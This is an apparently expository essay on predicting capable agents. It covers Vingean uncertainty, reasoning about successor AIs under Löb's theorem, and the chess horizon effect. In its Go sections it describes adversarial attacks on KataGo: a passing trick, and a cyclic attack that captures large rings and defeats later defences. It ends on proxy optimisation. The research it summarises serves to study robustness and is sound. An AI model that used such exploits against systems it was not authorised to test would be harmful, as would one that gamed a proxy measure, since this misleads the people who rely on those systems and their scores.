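K depends on how one counts disturbances and outcomes. *What is a Systems Approach?* (2008) calls the method of counting disturbances the key assumption that must hold for the law to apply to a real case. In chess, an opponent can play an astronomical number of different move sequences, but every finished game is a win, a draw or a loss. Most differences between the opponent's possible moves don't change the result, so the law gives no useful figure for how varied a program's replies must be. The program must still vary its replies, because one that stuck to a single memorised list of moves would soon reach an illegal move.

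Ashby applied the law to whole countries. He inferred that Hitler's power to regulate Germany amounted to one man-power, though he admitted that this still had to be tested. *An Information-Theoretic Formalism for Multiscale Structure in Complex Systems* (2014) gives a reason to doubt it. The traditional examples rest on the assumption that each disturbance needs its own reaction, but a regulator that can produce a large-scale response can counter a large-scale change with only a coarse description of it. For example, a dictator can send an army to a border with very few words.

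### Persistence and plasticity

In the same years, philosophers trying to define goal-directed behaviour without referring to minds arrived at a similar pattern. *Operationalizing Goal Directedness* (Lee and McShea, 2020) traces the two main features of goal-directedness through this literature. *Persistence* is the tendency to return to a course towards the goal after being knocked off it. *Plasticity* is the ability to find such a course from different starting points. A homing torpedo shows both. Passing whales may draw it off course, but it turns back towards the ship once they have gone, and it can reach the ship from the south or the west.

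A system that reaches one result under many conditions must vary its actions with the conditions, except to the extent that its surroundings absorb the differences. Gerd Sommerhoff (1950) said a goal-directed system must modify its behaviour in relation to its target, and R. B. Braithwaite (1953) treated plasticity as the distinguishing mark of goal-directed behaviour. Ernest Nagel required both persistence and plasticity, and argued that they arise from the way a system's parts respond to one another. Ashby matched four terms in his own scheme (disturbance, response, table and outcome) to four in Sommerhoff's. His law adds to these accounts a measure of how much the actions must vary.

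### The marble in the bowl

A marble in a bowl has both persistence and plasticity. It comes to rest at the bottom wherever someone releases it, and it rolls back there after a push. Yet hardly anyone would say it has a goal. In *Goal-directed systems and the good*, the philosopher Mark Bedau uses such cases to argue that these two properties can't define goal-directedness.

Nagel replied that the disturbing and restoring forces in a goal-directed system must be independent except for the balance that the system itself brings about. His example was the Watt governor, a pair of spinning arms that regulates the speed of a steam engine. When the governor is disconnected, any engine speed is compatible with any spread of the arms, so the link between them comes from how the machine is built. Bedau answers that this condition again counts the marble as goal-directed, because the bowl is also a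 structure, and the marble stops returning if someone smashes the bowl.

The marble is simple, but making it more complex might not give it a goal. Bedau imagines a very complicated pendulum that still has none. Its steel bob hangs on a rubber band from a balloon and swings over an electromagnet, and the length of the rubber band depends on the number of vehicles on the Golden Gate Bridge.

Bedau thinks that goal-directedness also requires value. On this view, if a creature's organ of balance were a marble in a bowl, the marble would be part of a goal-directed system because its movements would benefit the creature. This may be right about the ordinary meaning of "goal", but it is not much use for forecasting, since the marble moves the same way whether or not anyone benefits. A machine that skilfully pursued a result of no value to anyone would fail Bedau's test, but people would still have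 good reason to predict its results.

Okasha (2022), in *Goal Attributions in Biology*, judges that attempts to define goal-directedness by observable behaviour have failed. He thinks the best remaining candidate is an inner representation of the goal that helps to produce the behaviour, and that without one, people may only be projecting goals onto nature. In his example, the hunting spider *Portia* makes long detours around obstacles as if it had planned them, but experiments indicate that it follows a simple rule about horizontal lines in its field of vision. Someone who assumed that it had planned its route might therefore mispredict its path where the lines led away from the prey. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, examine both behavioural tests and searches for goals in a system's internal states, and conclude that nobody can measure goal-directedness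 objectively.

Lee and McShea instead treat goal-directedness as a matter of degree. They measured persistence as bias towards the goal beyond chance, and plasticity as how direct the system's path was, with a value of 1 for a straight line. For bacteria swimming towards a chemical attractant, persistence was mostly around 0.05 or lower, and plasticity was 0.71 or 0.50, depending on where they drew the finishing line. For a person feeling for a hidden heat source with one finger, persistence mostly ranged from 0.08 to 0.47, and plasticity was 0.18. Lee and McShea warn against comparing the two species because the tasks were so different, but persistence and plasticity seem partly independent in these figures. The experimenter must already know the goal to make these measurements, and no score separates a system with a goal from one without.

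Counting the marble as a borderline case does little harm for forecasting. In Ashby's terms, the bowl absorbs the variety in the starting positions, so the marble needs no regulator, although someone could count the force from the sloping side as a response, since Ashby's scheme leaves that choice to whoever draws up the table. An observer who can't see where the marble starts can forecast where it will end but not its path. But a ridge fixed across the bowl may stop the marble, as the card stops James's iron filings, whereas a driver who finds a fallen tree across the lane can turn round and take another road.

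## Forecasting the outcome without forecasting the actions

*Belief in Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, 2008) calls it remarkable that people can sometimes predict where a process will end without predicting its steps. One reader was unimpressed, because a pinball will end up in the hole at the bottom of the machine even though hardly anyone could say which bumpers it will hit. Another reader replied that the difference is whether you can calculate the outcome from the probabilities of the steps alone. You can for the pinball, if you know how likely it is to bounce each way at each bumper. But you can't calculate Kasparov's results from estimates of how likely he is to play each chess move, because the calculation would treat him as a player who picks moves at random with those probabilities, and he plays much better than such a player would.

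Yudkowsky's example was a chess spectator too weak to tell Kasparov from an ordinary grandmaster. The spectator guesses the next move by looking for the best one he can find himself, so his guess for a given position is the same whoever is playing. He still expects Kasparov to win, because his belief that Kasparov is the better player changes the probability he gives to the result without changing his forecast of any single move.

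Similarly, a passenger whose friend drives her to the airport through a city she doesn't know can't predict the turns, but she expects to arrive. She would expect this even if they had set out from a different district. According to *Belief in Intelligence*, she needs to believe that her friend wants her to catch the flight, plans well enough to get her there, and knows the city.

### From a story to a principle

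The term "Vingean uncertainty" comes from a problem in writing fiction. An author can't give a character a brilliant idea without having the idea first. The science fiction writer Vernor Vinge wanted to follow his story "Bookworm, Run!" with one about the first human with amplified intelligence. When he tried something like it, the editor John Campbell rejected it, writing "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." *Vingean uncertainty*, an article in the online encyclopedia Arbital, quotes Vinge's account.

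Authors can make a character seem smarter than they are by spending a week on a reply that the character makes in a second, or by arranging the plot so that the character's guesses turn out to be right. A person playing against a stronger chess machine has neither advantage.

Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* states that in any domain too complicated for perfect play, a less intelligent agent cannot predict the exact moves of a more intelligent one. The resulting state of mind is called Vingean uncertainty. For example, as people become more confident in a chess program's strength, they become surer that it will win but less sure what it will play next.

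The claim about the next move doesn't always hold. Random play is very hard to predict, so a program's moves would become easier to predict as it improved from random to competent play. The claim is most plausible for a program that starts out about as good as the observer and then improves.

A reader of *Belief in Intelligence* objected that none of this is strange, because every control system, even a room thermostat, behaves the same way. That is true of thermostats and Ashby's regulators, but anyone who knows the disturbance can easily predict how they will respond. Vinge's principle is about cases like chess, where a player can see the whole board and still can't predict a stronger opponent's move.

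### RandomBlue

Arbital uses a thought experiment to separate forecasts of moves from forecasts of results. Suppose Anna, a club player, is playing Deep Blue, and before each of its moves she writes down how likely she thinks each legal move is. If there are 20 legal moves and she has no idea which one is coming, she can give each 5%. She then plays a second game against RandomBlue, a program that picks each move at random according to the probabilities she would have written down for Deep Blue.

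Before any given move, Anna assigns the same probabilities to the moves each program might play. But she expects to lose to Deep Blue and has a good chance against RandomBlue. RandomBlue can only play moves she considered possible, and it sometimes plays one she gave a 2% probability because it looked poor.

This can happen only because Anna cannot work out everything that follows from the rules and the position. If she could, she would know the best move, her forecast for Deep Blue would put nearly all its probability on that move, and RandomBlue would play it too. Nobody can see all the consequences of what they know, an ability philosophers call *logical omniscience*.

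A surprising move also means something different depending on which program makes it. Suppose Deep Blue can either play an ordinary move or give up its queen. Anna thinks the ordinary move would give Deep Blue a 70% chance of winning. The sacrifice looks like a blunder that would leave Deep Blue with a 10% chance, but Anna thinks there is a 5% chance that it hides a forced win. She trusts Deep Blue to find the forced win if there is one, so she gives the sacrifice a probability of 5%. RandomBlue will also make the sacrifice 5% of the time, but it will do so regardless of whether a forced win exists. The table shows Anna's estimate of her opponent's chances of winning. It assumes that Deep Blue plays the rest of the game in both cases, to isolate the effect of this one move.

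| | Deep Blue chooses the move | RandomBlue chooses the move |
|---|---|---|
| Before the move | 71.5% | 67.2% |
| After the ordinary move | 70% | 70% |
| After the queen sacrifice | 100% | 14.5% |

If Deep Blue sacrifices its queen, Anna should conclude that she has lost, because Deep Blue would do that only if it had found a forced win. If RandomBlue makes the same sacrifice, it is very good news for her, because RandomBlue draws its moves at random, regardless of whether they lead to a win.

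Deep Blue's ordinary move also changes Anna's estimate. It falls from 71.5% to 70% because she now knows that the sacrifice, which Deep Blue didn't play, would have been a mistake.

A surprising move could just mean that the move Anna expected was worse than she thought. But a real game offers many alternatives, and the move Deep Blue played also had to score better than all of them. Arbital concludes that a very unexpected move from Deep Blue mostly indicates that it found something good that its opponent had missed. This assumes that Deep Blue is trying to win. A skilful program with some other aim would also surprise Anna, but its surprises wouldn't necessarily be bad for her.

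### A maze with ten forks

Anna's numbers were guesses, but in a maze we can calculate the difference between the two kinds of player exactly. Suppose a maze has ten forks in a row, each with a left and a right branch, and a wrong turn at any fork leads to a dead end with no way back. Only one of the 2^10, or 1,024, possible sequences of turns leads to the exit. An observer has a plan of the maze but doesn't have time to work out the path, so every sequence looks equally likely to be the right one.

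Two people enter the maze on separate occasions. The solver has worked out the path and follows it, while the walker tosses a coin at each fork. For both people, the observer forecasts each turn at 50:50 and gives each of the 1,024 possible sequences of turns a probability of 1/1,024. Yet the solver is certain to get out, while the walker has a 1 in 1,024 chance.

Write M for the correct sequence and A for the sequence the person takes. The person escapes if A equals M, so the chance of escape is

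P(escape) = Σ P(M = m) · P(A = m | M = m)

where the sum runs over all 1,024 sequences m. For the solver, the last factor is always 1, and the sum is 1. For the walker it is always 1/1,024, and so is the sum. A forecast of the actions contains only the probabilities of A, which are the same for both. What the observer needs to know is how A depends on M, that is, how the person's actions are correlated with the map. The solver's turns carry all 10 bits of information about the correct path and the walker's carry none, just as random responses did nothing to steady Ashby's dial.

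Most real agents fall somewhere between the solver and the walker. Someone who gets each fork right 90% of the time, independently of the others, has a 0.9^10, or about 35%, chance of escaping. At 99% per fork, the chance rises to about 90%. All of these people look the same to the observer at every fork. A forecast of the outcome therefore depends heavily on an estimate of competence, and over a long task a small error in that estimate can change the forecast greatly.

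To tell a solver from a walker, the observer has to learn something about the map, because both are equally likely to produce any sequence of turns. If someone reveals the correct turn at one fork and the person took it, the odds that this is a solver double. One wrong turn rules out a perfect solver. If the observer initially thought the two equally likely and then sees the person come out at the exit, the odds are 1,024 to 1 in favour of the solver. This is why a record of results can justify confidence in a chess program even for people who learn nothing from its moves.

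If the observer works out the path after all, the solver's turns become certain, while the walker's are still 50:50.

### Would predicting a cleverer agent make someone as clever?

In *Unpredictability of AI*, Yampolskiy (2019) gives a proof of Vinge's principle that seems almost too easy. Yampolskiy defines a superintelligence as a system smarter than any person. If a person could accurately predict its decisions, that person could make the same decisions and would be as smart as the superintelligence, which contradicts the definition. Yampolskiy concludes that even someone who knows such a system's final goals cannot "precisely and consistently" predict its specific actions.

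The doubtful step is the inference that anyone who can predict an agent's decisions must be as smart as the agent. If a much cleverer friend promises to come to dinner at eight, the friend will probably arrive at eight, and the host can predict this without being as clever. The inference holds only if the predictor works out the decisions by their own reasoning, across the whole range of situations, and soon enough to use them.

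It also fails if the predictor can use a machine. Arbital limits its principle to prediction "without machine aid", and a reader wondered whether Deep Blue is better than people at chess or just faster, since people could run its program by hand. A person with the program and a great deal of paper could play as well as Deep Blue. The proof doesn't rule this out, because the definition of superintelligence compares the machine with people who don't have such help.

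An operator could also put machine aid to practical use by running an isolated copy of a system, reading off its next action and then deciding whether to let the original take it. The operator would know the action in advance but would still have to judge whether it is a good one. Likewise, Anna could be shown Deep Blue's next move without learning why it wins.

Yampolskiy acknowledges that people may predict a superintelligence better than chance. In the maze, a person who can predict nine in ten of the solver's turns, and copies those predictions, still gets out only about 35% of the time. A person can therefore predict the solver very well and still be much less capable, and the proof rules out only perfect prediction. Yampolskiy adds that surprise should grow with the difference in intelligence, but he offers this as a rule of thumb, without proof.

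People can also make broad predictions about agents whose actions they can't foresee. Yampolskiy collects several examples. Bostrom expected that a superintelligence would colonise space in a sphere growing at a substantial fraction of the speed of light, and that competition between several superintelligences would make some of their behaviour economically rational. The physicists Israeli and Goldenfeld found processes whose details can only be computed step by step, but whose large-scale behaviour follows simpler rules. In an Arbital thought experiment about a giant alien machine, an engineer could recognise the machine's superconducting cables as an efficient way to move electricity without knowing what the electricity was for. Many different goals require energy, so an agent's methods are sometimes easier to predict than its goals.

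Predicting what an agent will *not* do is often easier still. *Cognitive uncontainability* (Yudkowsky, 2015) describes a novice who can't imagine every move a strong chess program might play but knows it won't reach out and knock over the board. The novice's certainty depends on the program having no arm, not on how it chooses moves, so the novice would have to reconsider if someone connected it to one.

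Physical law can similarly rule out some outcomes. Arbital's contributors, in a passage quoted by Yampolskiy, argue that chemists understand their subject well enough to be confident that no intelligence, however great, will turn lead into gold with ordinary reagents. The contributors are much less confident about human psychology, where people keep discovering surprising ways to influence one another. An exclusion is only as reliable as the observer's knowledge of the domain. Some exclusions can be proved as theorems, and these theorems become important when a system's goal comes from training.

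Yampolskiy also concludes that unpredictability will forever make completely safe AI impossible, but this doesn't follow from his proof. Safety requires that none of the actions a system might take is harmful, and it is sometimes possible to establish this without knowing which action it will take. For example, Deep Blue's moves were unpredictable but harmless. He also cites Rice's theorem, under which no general procedure can decide for every program whether it will show a given non-trivial behaviour. But the theorem doesn't stop engineers from proving things about a particular program, or from writing programs that make the proof easy. There may be other reasons to doubt that anyone can guarantee complete safety, such as that engineers may have misunderstood the world the program acts in.

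Vinge's principle doesn't apply in very simple domains. A careful person can draw every game of noughts and crosses, even against a superintelligence. Arbital makes an exception for closed domains like this, where people already know the best play. The exact moves may still be hard to predict, because several are equally good and the opponent has no reason to prefer one.

### What a surprise is worth to a limited player

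The AI researcher Richard Ngo has criticised the theory of games like chess for neglecting the kind of reasoning Anna used when she saw the queen sacrifice. Minimax is correct for a player who can search the whole tree, but a player who has to stop early should consider that the opponent may have seen further. A move that looks surprisingly bad may be part of a tactic the player has missed, and if the opponent's moves keep turning out surprisingly good, the player should raise their estimate of the opponent's skill. Ngo grants that Yudkowsky discussed some of this as Vingean uncertainty, but suspects that people underrate its importance because they lack good technical language for it. When a reader pointed out that minimax with unlimited computation would handle all these cases, Ngo agreed that his complaint was about limited players.

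He suggests that players should value a position *given that the opponent chose to go there*. Similarly, a dealer in a financial market who offers a share at its average value will lose money to buyers who know that it is worth more, so the price should be the share's expected value given that somebody wants to buy it. Anna's estimate of 100% after Deep Blue's sacrifice is a value of this kind, while her estimate of 14.5% after RandomBlue's is the value of the same position when nobody chose it for a reason.

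But the answer depends on what else the opponent could have played. An opponent who gives up a queen for nothing has probably set a trap if they had several good moves, but may just be desperate if their position was already lost. So to evaluate one position, a player would have to evaluate the alternatives at every earlier move, and Ngo doesn't know how to do this without searching the whole tree again.

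### Kasparov and the rook move

In 1997 Kasparov may have credited Deep Blue with a plan it didn't have. Late in the first game of their match, when Deep Blue was losing badly, it moved a rook for no obvious purpose. Kasparov soon won. That evening he and his assistants looked for a reason for the move. They found that a more natural move would have led to checkmate some twenty moves later, and concluded that Deep Blue had calculated that far ahead.

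In his 2012 book *The Signal and the Noise*, the statistician Nate Silver gave a different explanation. Murray Campbell, one of Deep Blue's builders, told him that a software fault had left the program unable to choose a move, so it had played a random one. For that one move, Kasparov had been playing something like RandomBlue, but he had read the move as if Deep Blue had chosen it.

*Chess and Informatics* records that Deep Blue went on to win the match 3.5 to 2.5. Kasparov resigned the second game in a position that analysts later thought he could have drawn. Silver suggests that the rook move had shaken him, which is possible, but nobody can know what he would have done without it.

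Kasparov's reasoning was sound if he could be certain that the program was working, but it fails once one allows even a small chance of a fault. Suppose he had thought there was a 1 in 1,000 chance that a fault would make the program choose at random from 30 legal moves, and a 1 in 100,000 chance that a working program would make this odd rook move. The probability of a fault that produced the move is then 1/1,000 × 1/30, or about 1 in 30,000. That is more than three times the probability that a working program played it, so he should have been about 77% sure of a fault. If the move had been less odd, with a 1 in 1,000 chance that a working program would play it, the deep plan would have been about 30 times as likely as a fault.

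These figures are invented, but the calculation shows the danger of ruling out a fault. An observer who assigns zero probability to a fault has to explain every bad move as a deep one, and the worse the move looks, the deeper the plan has to be. Ngo's point about alternatives also applies, because Deep Blue's position was already lost, and a strange move from a lost position is weak evidence of a plan.

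### Approving a successor

Unlike a spectator or an opponent, somebody who builds an agent has to forecast its results before it has done anything. *Vingean reflection* is Arbital's name for reasoning about a thinking system, especially one similar to the reasoner, without being able to predict its exact outputs. Deep Blue's programmers did this informally. The problem is harder for an AI system that improves itself, because it has to reason about later versions that may be far more intelligent than it is. Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit research group, consider this case in a paper introduced by MIRI's *New report* (2015).

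Such an agent can't check its successor's actions one at a time, since it can't predict what they will be. It has to establish something about all of them together:

for every action b, if the successor takes b, then b is safe

Arbital expresses this as a rule that the successor's actions may appear only inside quantifiers (phrases such as "for every action"). The guarantee that Deep Blue would make only legal moves had this form.

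The agent also needs its successor to apply the same standard to the next successor, and so on. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) say that a set of properties *tiles* if an agent with those properties has no motive to change them over time. The word comes from floor tiles, which repeat the same pattern. Similarly, they define one agent as trusting another if it would not prefer to modify the other, given the chance. This definition also covers people deciding whether to trust an AI system's decisions.

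### The obstacle from Löb's theorem

Early work on tiling considered agents that rely on formal proof. Suppose an agent takes an action only if it can prove, in some mathematical theory T, that the action is safe. It wants to build a faster successor that follows the same rule and uses the same theory. It might reason that if the successor takes action b, the successor must have proved in T that b is safe, and therefore b is safe.

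This looks harmless, but it assumes that whatever T proves is true, and the agent has to prove that assumption in T as well. A theorem by the logician Martin Löb prevents this. Write □φ for "T proves φ". For any theory that includes basic arithmetic, Löb's theorem states that

if T proves (□φ → φ), then T proves φ

If T could prove, for every statement φ, that T's proving φ implies φ, then T would prove every statement, including that 0 = 1 and that any harmful action is safe. A consistent theory therefore can't prove in general that whatever it proves is true. *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic* describes the consequence roughly as a mathematical system being able to prove only weaker systems trustworthy.

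An agent can still approve a successor that uses a weaker theory. For example, given a theory T₀, T₁ can be T₀ plus the assumption that T₀ is sound, T₂ can be T₁ plus the assumption that T₁ is sound, and so on up to T₁₀. An agent that uses T₁₀ can approve a successor that uses T₉, which can approve one that uses T₈. After ten successors, the chain reaches T₀ and has to stop. Each version may be faster than the one before, but it can justify less.

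Careless ways around the obstacle can be worse. *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2014) describes the *procrastination paradox*, in which faulty reasoning lets an agent put off an important task forever. Suppose the agent has to press a button at some point, but it doesn't matter when. Today it proves that tomorrow's version will make sure the button gets pressed, so it doesn't press the button itself. Tomorrow's version reasons the same way about the day after. Every version has a proof that the button will be pressed, but none ever presses it. The passenger could ignore the individual turns because her friend was making them, but here each version fails to act because it is confident about the outcome.

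### What later work resolved

A more promising approach replaces proof with probability. In 2013 Paul Christiano, Yudkowsky and two colleagues devised a system that assigns probabilities to statements, including statements about its own probabilities, without contradiction. Demski and colleagues point out that no computer could feasibly run it. In the same year Stuart Armstrong observed that Löb's theorem doesn't carry over to probabilistic reasoning. This removed the obstacle, but he didn't show that any agent would trust its successors.

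Demski and colleagues tried to supply such a result, with what they describe as proof sketches. Their agents choose whatever has the highest expected utility, where utility is a number for how much the agent values an outcome. The agents follow *updateless decision theory*, which recommends the action that the agent would have wanted to commit to before it knew which situation it would face. In one version of this theory, the agent chooses its whole policy at the start. It then has no motive to modify itself, provided that its rewards depend only on what it does and not on how it thinks. But this kind of trust means little, because the agent has already made all its later decisions.

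Their more interesting theorem is about an agent that makes each decision as it comes. The agent doesn't know what it will choose later, only that the choice will follow the same rule. The maze shows why this can be enough. At the entrance, the solver could commit to turning left at the seventh fork, but if it hasn't yet worked out that part of the maze, this has a 50% chance of being right. If it decides later, when it will have worked out the path, it will certainly be right, so it has no reason to commit early. The proof uses the same reasoning. Forcing a particular action later is worth at most as much as the best combination of actions now and later, and the agent expects to do at least that well by leaving the later choice to its own rule.

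The theorem needs strong assumptions. Each self-modification may change only one later choice, so the theorem doesn't cover an agent that rewrites all of its code. The agent must also rate its unknown later choice at least as highly as if it had already worked out the best option. Demski and colleagues compare this to knowing how good one's next chess move will be before knowing what the move is, and they admit that it comes close to violating Vinge's principle. *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax* relaxes this requirement. If the agent underrates its later choice by at most ε, no self-modification will look better to it by more than ε. The agent could fully trust its later choice only if this error shrank towards zero for every available modification as the agent learned, which the result doesn't guarantee.

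A fuller theory would have to describe the beliefs of an agent that can't work out everything that follows from what it knows, as Anna couldn't when she faced RandomBlue. Demski and colleagues start from *logical induction*, a 2016 framework for such beliefs, in which the agent's probabilities become more coherent the longer it computes. But the agent's early beliefs can be almost anything, which is awkward for a decision theory under which the agent should do what it would have committed to at the beginning.

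The probabilities in these theorems are also the agent's own beliefs, which need not be accurate. The assumption about later choices even allows the agent to overrate those choices. An agent convinced that its later self can solve mazes will not interfere with that later self, even if the later self is going to toss a coin at every fork.

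## Where reliable pursuit of the outcome breaks down

The solver gets out of the maze because its map is accurate. Suppose the owner has moved a wall since the map was drawn, so that the correct turn at the seventh fork is now right instead of left. A solver that follows the old map will never get out, however carefully it worked out the path, while the walker who tosses coins still has a 1 in 1,024 chance of escaping on each attempt.

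A solver uses its world model to choose a plan, and more thinking can't make up for an error in that model. Suppose a file-management system's world model says that a command deletes a temporary copy, when it actually deletes the original. The system will then misjudge every plan that uses the command. A longer search can even make the result worse. Suppose a map shows a thousand routes across a city, and one of them looks shortest only because the map includes a bridge that no longer exists. A driver who compares ten routes picked at random has a 1% chance of choosing that route, while one who compares all thousand is certain to choose it.

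Chess programs mostly avoid this problem because the rules give them an exact world model. But they can still lose by stopping their search too early.

### The horizon effect

Suppose a chess program searches six plies ahead, and after any ordinary move its opponent can trap one of its bishops and take it on the sixth ply. A bishop is worth about three pawns, so the program scores all of these moves at −3. It can also offer a pawn that the opponent has to take at once. The offer and the capture delay the loss of the bishop by two plies, to the eighth ply, which is beyond the program's search. The program therefore scores this line at −1 and gives up the pawn.

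On its next turn the program is in the same position with one pawn fewer, so it gives up another pawn, and then a third. When it has no more pawns to offer this way, it loses the bishop too. It is now down six points instead of the three it would have lost by giving up the bishop at the start. Each choice was correct according to the scores the program had computed. The computer scientist Hans Berliner named this the *horizon effect* in 1973, because the threat still exists beyond the point where the search stops.

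A program that searches further ahead still has a horizon. Programmers therefore made programs search unsettled positions more deeply than quiet ones. Stockfish played out captures, and Deep Blue extended its search for forcing moves. This helps when the danger is a series of captures, but less when it begins with a quiet move that the extra search leaves out. People who played against such programs learned to exploit this by avoiding sharp fights, in which the program would calculate better than they could, and building up small advantages that would matter only in the endgame, far beyond the point where the program's search stopped.

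Because of the horizon effect, a program's record of wins is limited evidence that it will keep winning. It may win hundreds of games in which every danger arrives within a dozen plies and still lose to an opponent whose threats take longer to develop.

### An opponent trained to find the weakness

The best evidence on this point comes from Go. KataGo, released in 2019, is the strongest open-source Go program and plays far better than any human. Like AlphaZero, it learns by playing against itself and chooses moves by tree search. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, asked whether a program this strong still had weaknesses that another program could learn to exploit.

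Wang and colleagues trained an attacker on games against a frozen copy of KataGo. The attacker learned only from its own moves, because the aim was to beat KataGo, not imitate it. When it searched ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. It could run the network on any position but couldn't inspect its internals. The attacker began with random parameters and would have lost every game, so they first trained it against early, weak versions of KataGo, then against stronger ones that searched more.

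The first attacker, trained with 0.13% as much computation as KataGo, won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search. A game of Go ends when both players pass, and the attacker won by tricking KataGo into passing while a few of the attacker's stones were still scattered inside KataGo's territory. Human players would normally agree that these stones were dead and remove them, but under the computer rules KataGo had trained with, the stones cancelled KataGo's points for the area. After Wang and colleagues stopped KataGo from passing too early, the attacker lost all 1,000 of its games.

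The researchers then trained a second attacker against the corrected program, using about 14% as much computation as was used to train KataGo. This attacker found a much more serious weakness. In what is called the *cyclic attack*, it got KataGo to form a large ring of stones, then surrounded the ring and captured it. KataGo usually estimated its chance of winning at over 99% for most of the game, and often detected the danger only one move before it lost the ring.

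The second attacker won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo when KataGo ran 4,096 simulations (called *visits*) per move, enough to make it much stronger than the best human players. KataGo still lost 82% of its games with a million visits per move and 72% with ten million, which take more than an hour per move on a good home computer. The last two figures come from only 50 games each, so the true loss rate at ten million visits could be anywhere from about 58% to 84%.

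More search helped KataGo only slowly, probably because its network also guides the search. If the network rates the ring as safe, it also rates the lines in which the ring is captured as poor for the attacker, so the search rarely explores them. If KataGo's only problem had been stopping its search too early, it should have recovered with much less extra search.

The attacker was a poor Go player that lost to amateurs, yet it beat KataGo, a program that beats professionals. Go players therefore can't all be ranked in a single order of skill, just as rock, paper and scissors can't be ranked. KataGo's high rank came from its results against the opponents it had played, which were mostly copies of itself. An idealised form of self-play would eventually produce a player that no opponent could exploit, but real training stops long before that and seldom reaches positions that neither copy benefits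 from creating.

People could also learn the attack. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the team, studied the attacker's games and then won more than 90% of his games against a highly ranked KataGo program on a public server, without computer help. He won even after giving it a nine-stone handicap, with which a professional would beat practically anyone.

The attacker did much worse against other programs, winning 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo. Its search still assumed that the opponent would reply as KataGo would, so its world model was wrong and it repeatedly met unexpected replies. The drop may also be partly because the other programs' weaknesses differ from KataGo's. But Pelrine, who could adapt, also beat Leela Zero.

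### The attempts at defence

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting 0.08% of the program's self-play games from positions in which a cyclic attack was already under way, so that it would learn to handle them. By May 2023, the original attacker won none of 50 games, even when KataGo ran only 32 visits per move. Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker further against the new version, and it won 47% of games with a slightly different cyclic attack when KataGo ran 4,096 visits per move.

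Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested whether three stronger defences would hold. First, they tested later versions of KataGo, which had more than twice as much of this defensive training. Second, they ran nine rounds in which an attacker learned to beat the program and the program learned to beat the attacker. Third, they built a Go program on a different kind of network, the vision transformer. KataGo's developer had suggested that the original type of network, which builds up its view of the board from small neighbourhoods, might be judging the safety of groups by a local rule that fails for large rings.

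The table shows how newly trained attackers did against each defence. *Beyond the Board*, the team's less technical account, adds the result for the December 2023 version at 65,536 visits.

| Defended program | Visits per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, May 2023 | 4,096 | 47% |
| KataGo, May 2023 | 100,000 | 17.5% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 65,536 | 27% |
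| KataGo, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

Every defence in the table could be beaten. The figures come from different attackers with different amounts of training, so they don't show whether KataGo became safer from one year to the next. The vision transformer also lost to cyclic attacks, so the original type of network can't be the only cause, and self-play becomes a more likely one.

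The defences had some effect. Another attacker, trained from an early starting point against the program after nine rounds, won 81% of its games at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096. Each defence worked well against the attacks it had trained on but badly against variations, even though the new rings looked almost the same to a human as the old ones and were no harder to defend. One attacker also found a different weakness in the December 2023 version. It got KataGo to give away two stones for nothing, and won 91% of its games at 512 visits.

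Tseng and colleagues consider Go an unusually easy place to build a robust program. KataGo is far stronger than any human, the attacker can only make legal moves, and the defenders knew which weakness to remove. Their results therefore give little reason to expect that systems in messier domains will become robust just by getting better on average. But the results don't show that every strong program has a weakness this large. Self-play may be especially likely to leave such gaps, and Tseng and colleagues suggest training against a wider variety of opponents.

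*Unsound Search with Policy and Value Networks* (2026) gives a smaller example from the card game Legends of Code and Magic. Programs that were closely matched against each other ended up 28 percentage points apart when each faced a learner trained to beat it. The size of this gap is uncertain because there was only one training run for each program tested, but direct play between the programs had evidently not revealed the gap.

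KataGo has trained further since the 2024 tests, so they don't show how easily a new attacker could beat the current version. Its strength in ordinary play is clearer from three games it played in Seoul in July 2026 against Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, who received a two-stone handicap worth about 18 points. KataGo won the first game and Shin won the other two. According to The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026), Shin won the last game by responding calmly and playing for territory, so the match provides little evidence about cyclic attacks.

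Shin thought KataGo's weakness was that it did not take desperate risks when it was behind. If so, its model of the opponent may be part of the cause. A program that searches as if its opponent were a copy of itself predicts a correct reply to every trap, so it tends not to set traps that a human might miss.

The best player in the world needed a two-stone handicap to beat KataGo by normal means, while Pelrine had been able to give an earlier version nine stones and still win. An observer forecasting KataGo's next game therefore needs to know who the opponent is and what they have studied. A long record of wins supports a forecast for opponents like those in the record, but only a much weaker one for someone who has spent months looking for the one kind of position it doesn't contain.

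### When nobody can write down a win

KataGo was pursuing the right objective, winning the game, when it lost to the cyclic attack. It lost under the same rules it used in training. The passing trick was closer to a dispute over what counts as winning, but the players could settle that by choosing a set of rules before the game.

Most things people want have no such rules. A hospital wants healthy patients, a school wants educated pupils, and a software company wants a program its customers can rely on. None of them can compute these things, so they measure something else, such as readmissions, exam results or the share of tests a program passes. A measurable stand-in for what someone wants is called a *proxy*.

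A chess program's evaluation function is a proxy for winning, but every game ends with a clear result, so programmers can discover that the function overvalues bishops and correct it. The developers of a system that writes business advice may wait years to find out whether the advice was good, and may still disagree about it then.

A good proxy correlates with the true value in ordinary cases. It becomes less reliable when a system searches through many options for the one with the highest score, because a high score can come from a high true value or from a large error in the proxy, and the search selects for both.

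### The arithmetic of selection

Write V for an option's true value and X for the error in the proxy. The score is

U = V + X

Suppose that V and X are independent and that both follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. A system picks an option with a score of 4. Because V and X have the same distribution, each contributes half of that score on average, so the option's expected true value is 2.

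More generally, when both are normal with mean 0,

E[V | U = u] = u × Var(V) / (Var(V) + Var(X))

With an error variance of 3 instead of 1, an option that scores 4 has an expected true value of only 1. If the proxy has no error, its true value is 4.

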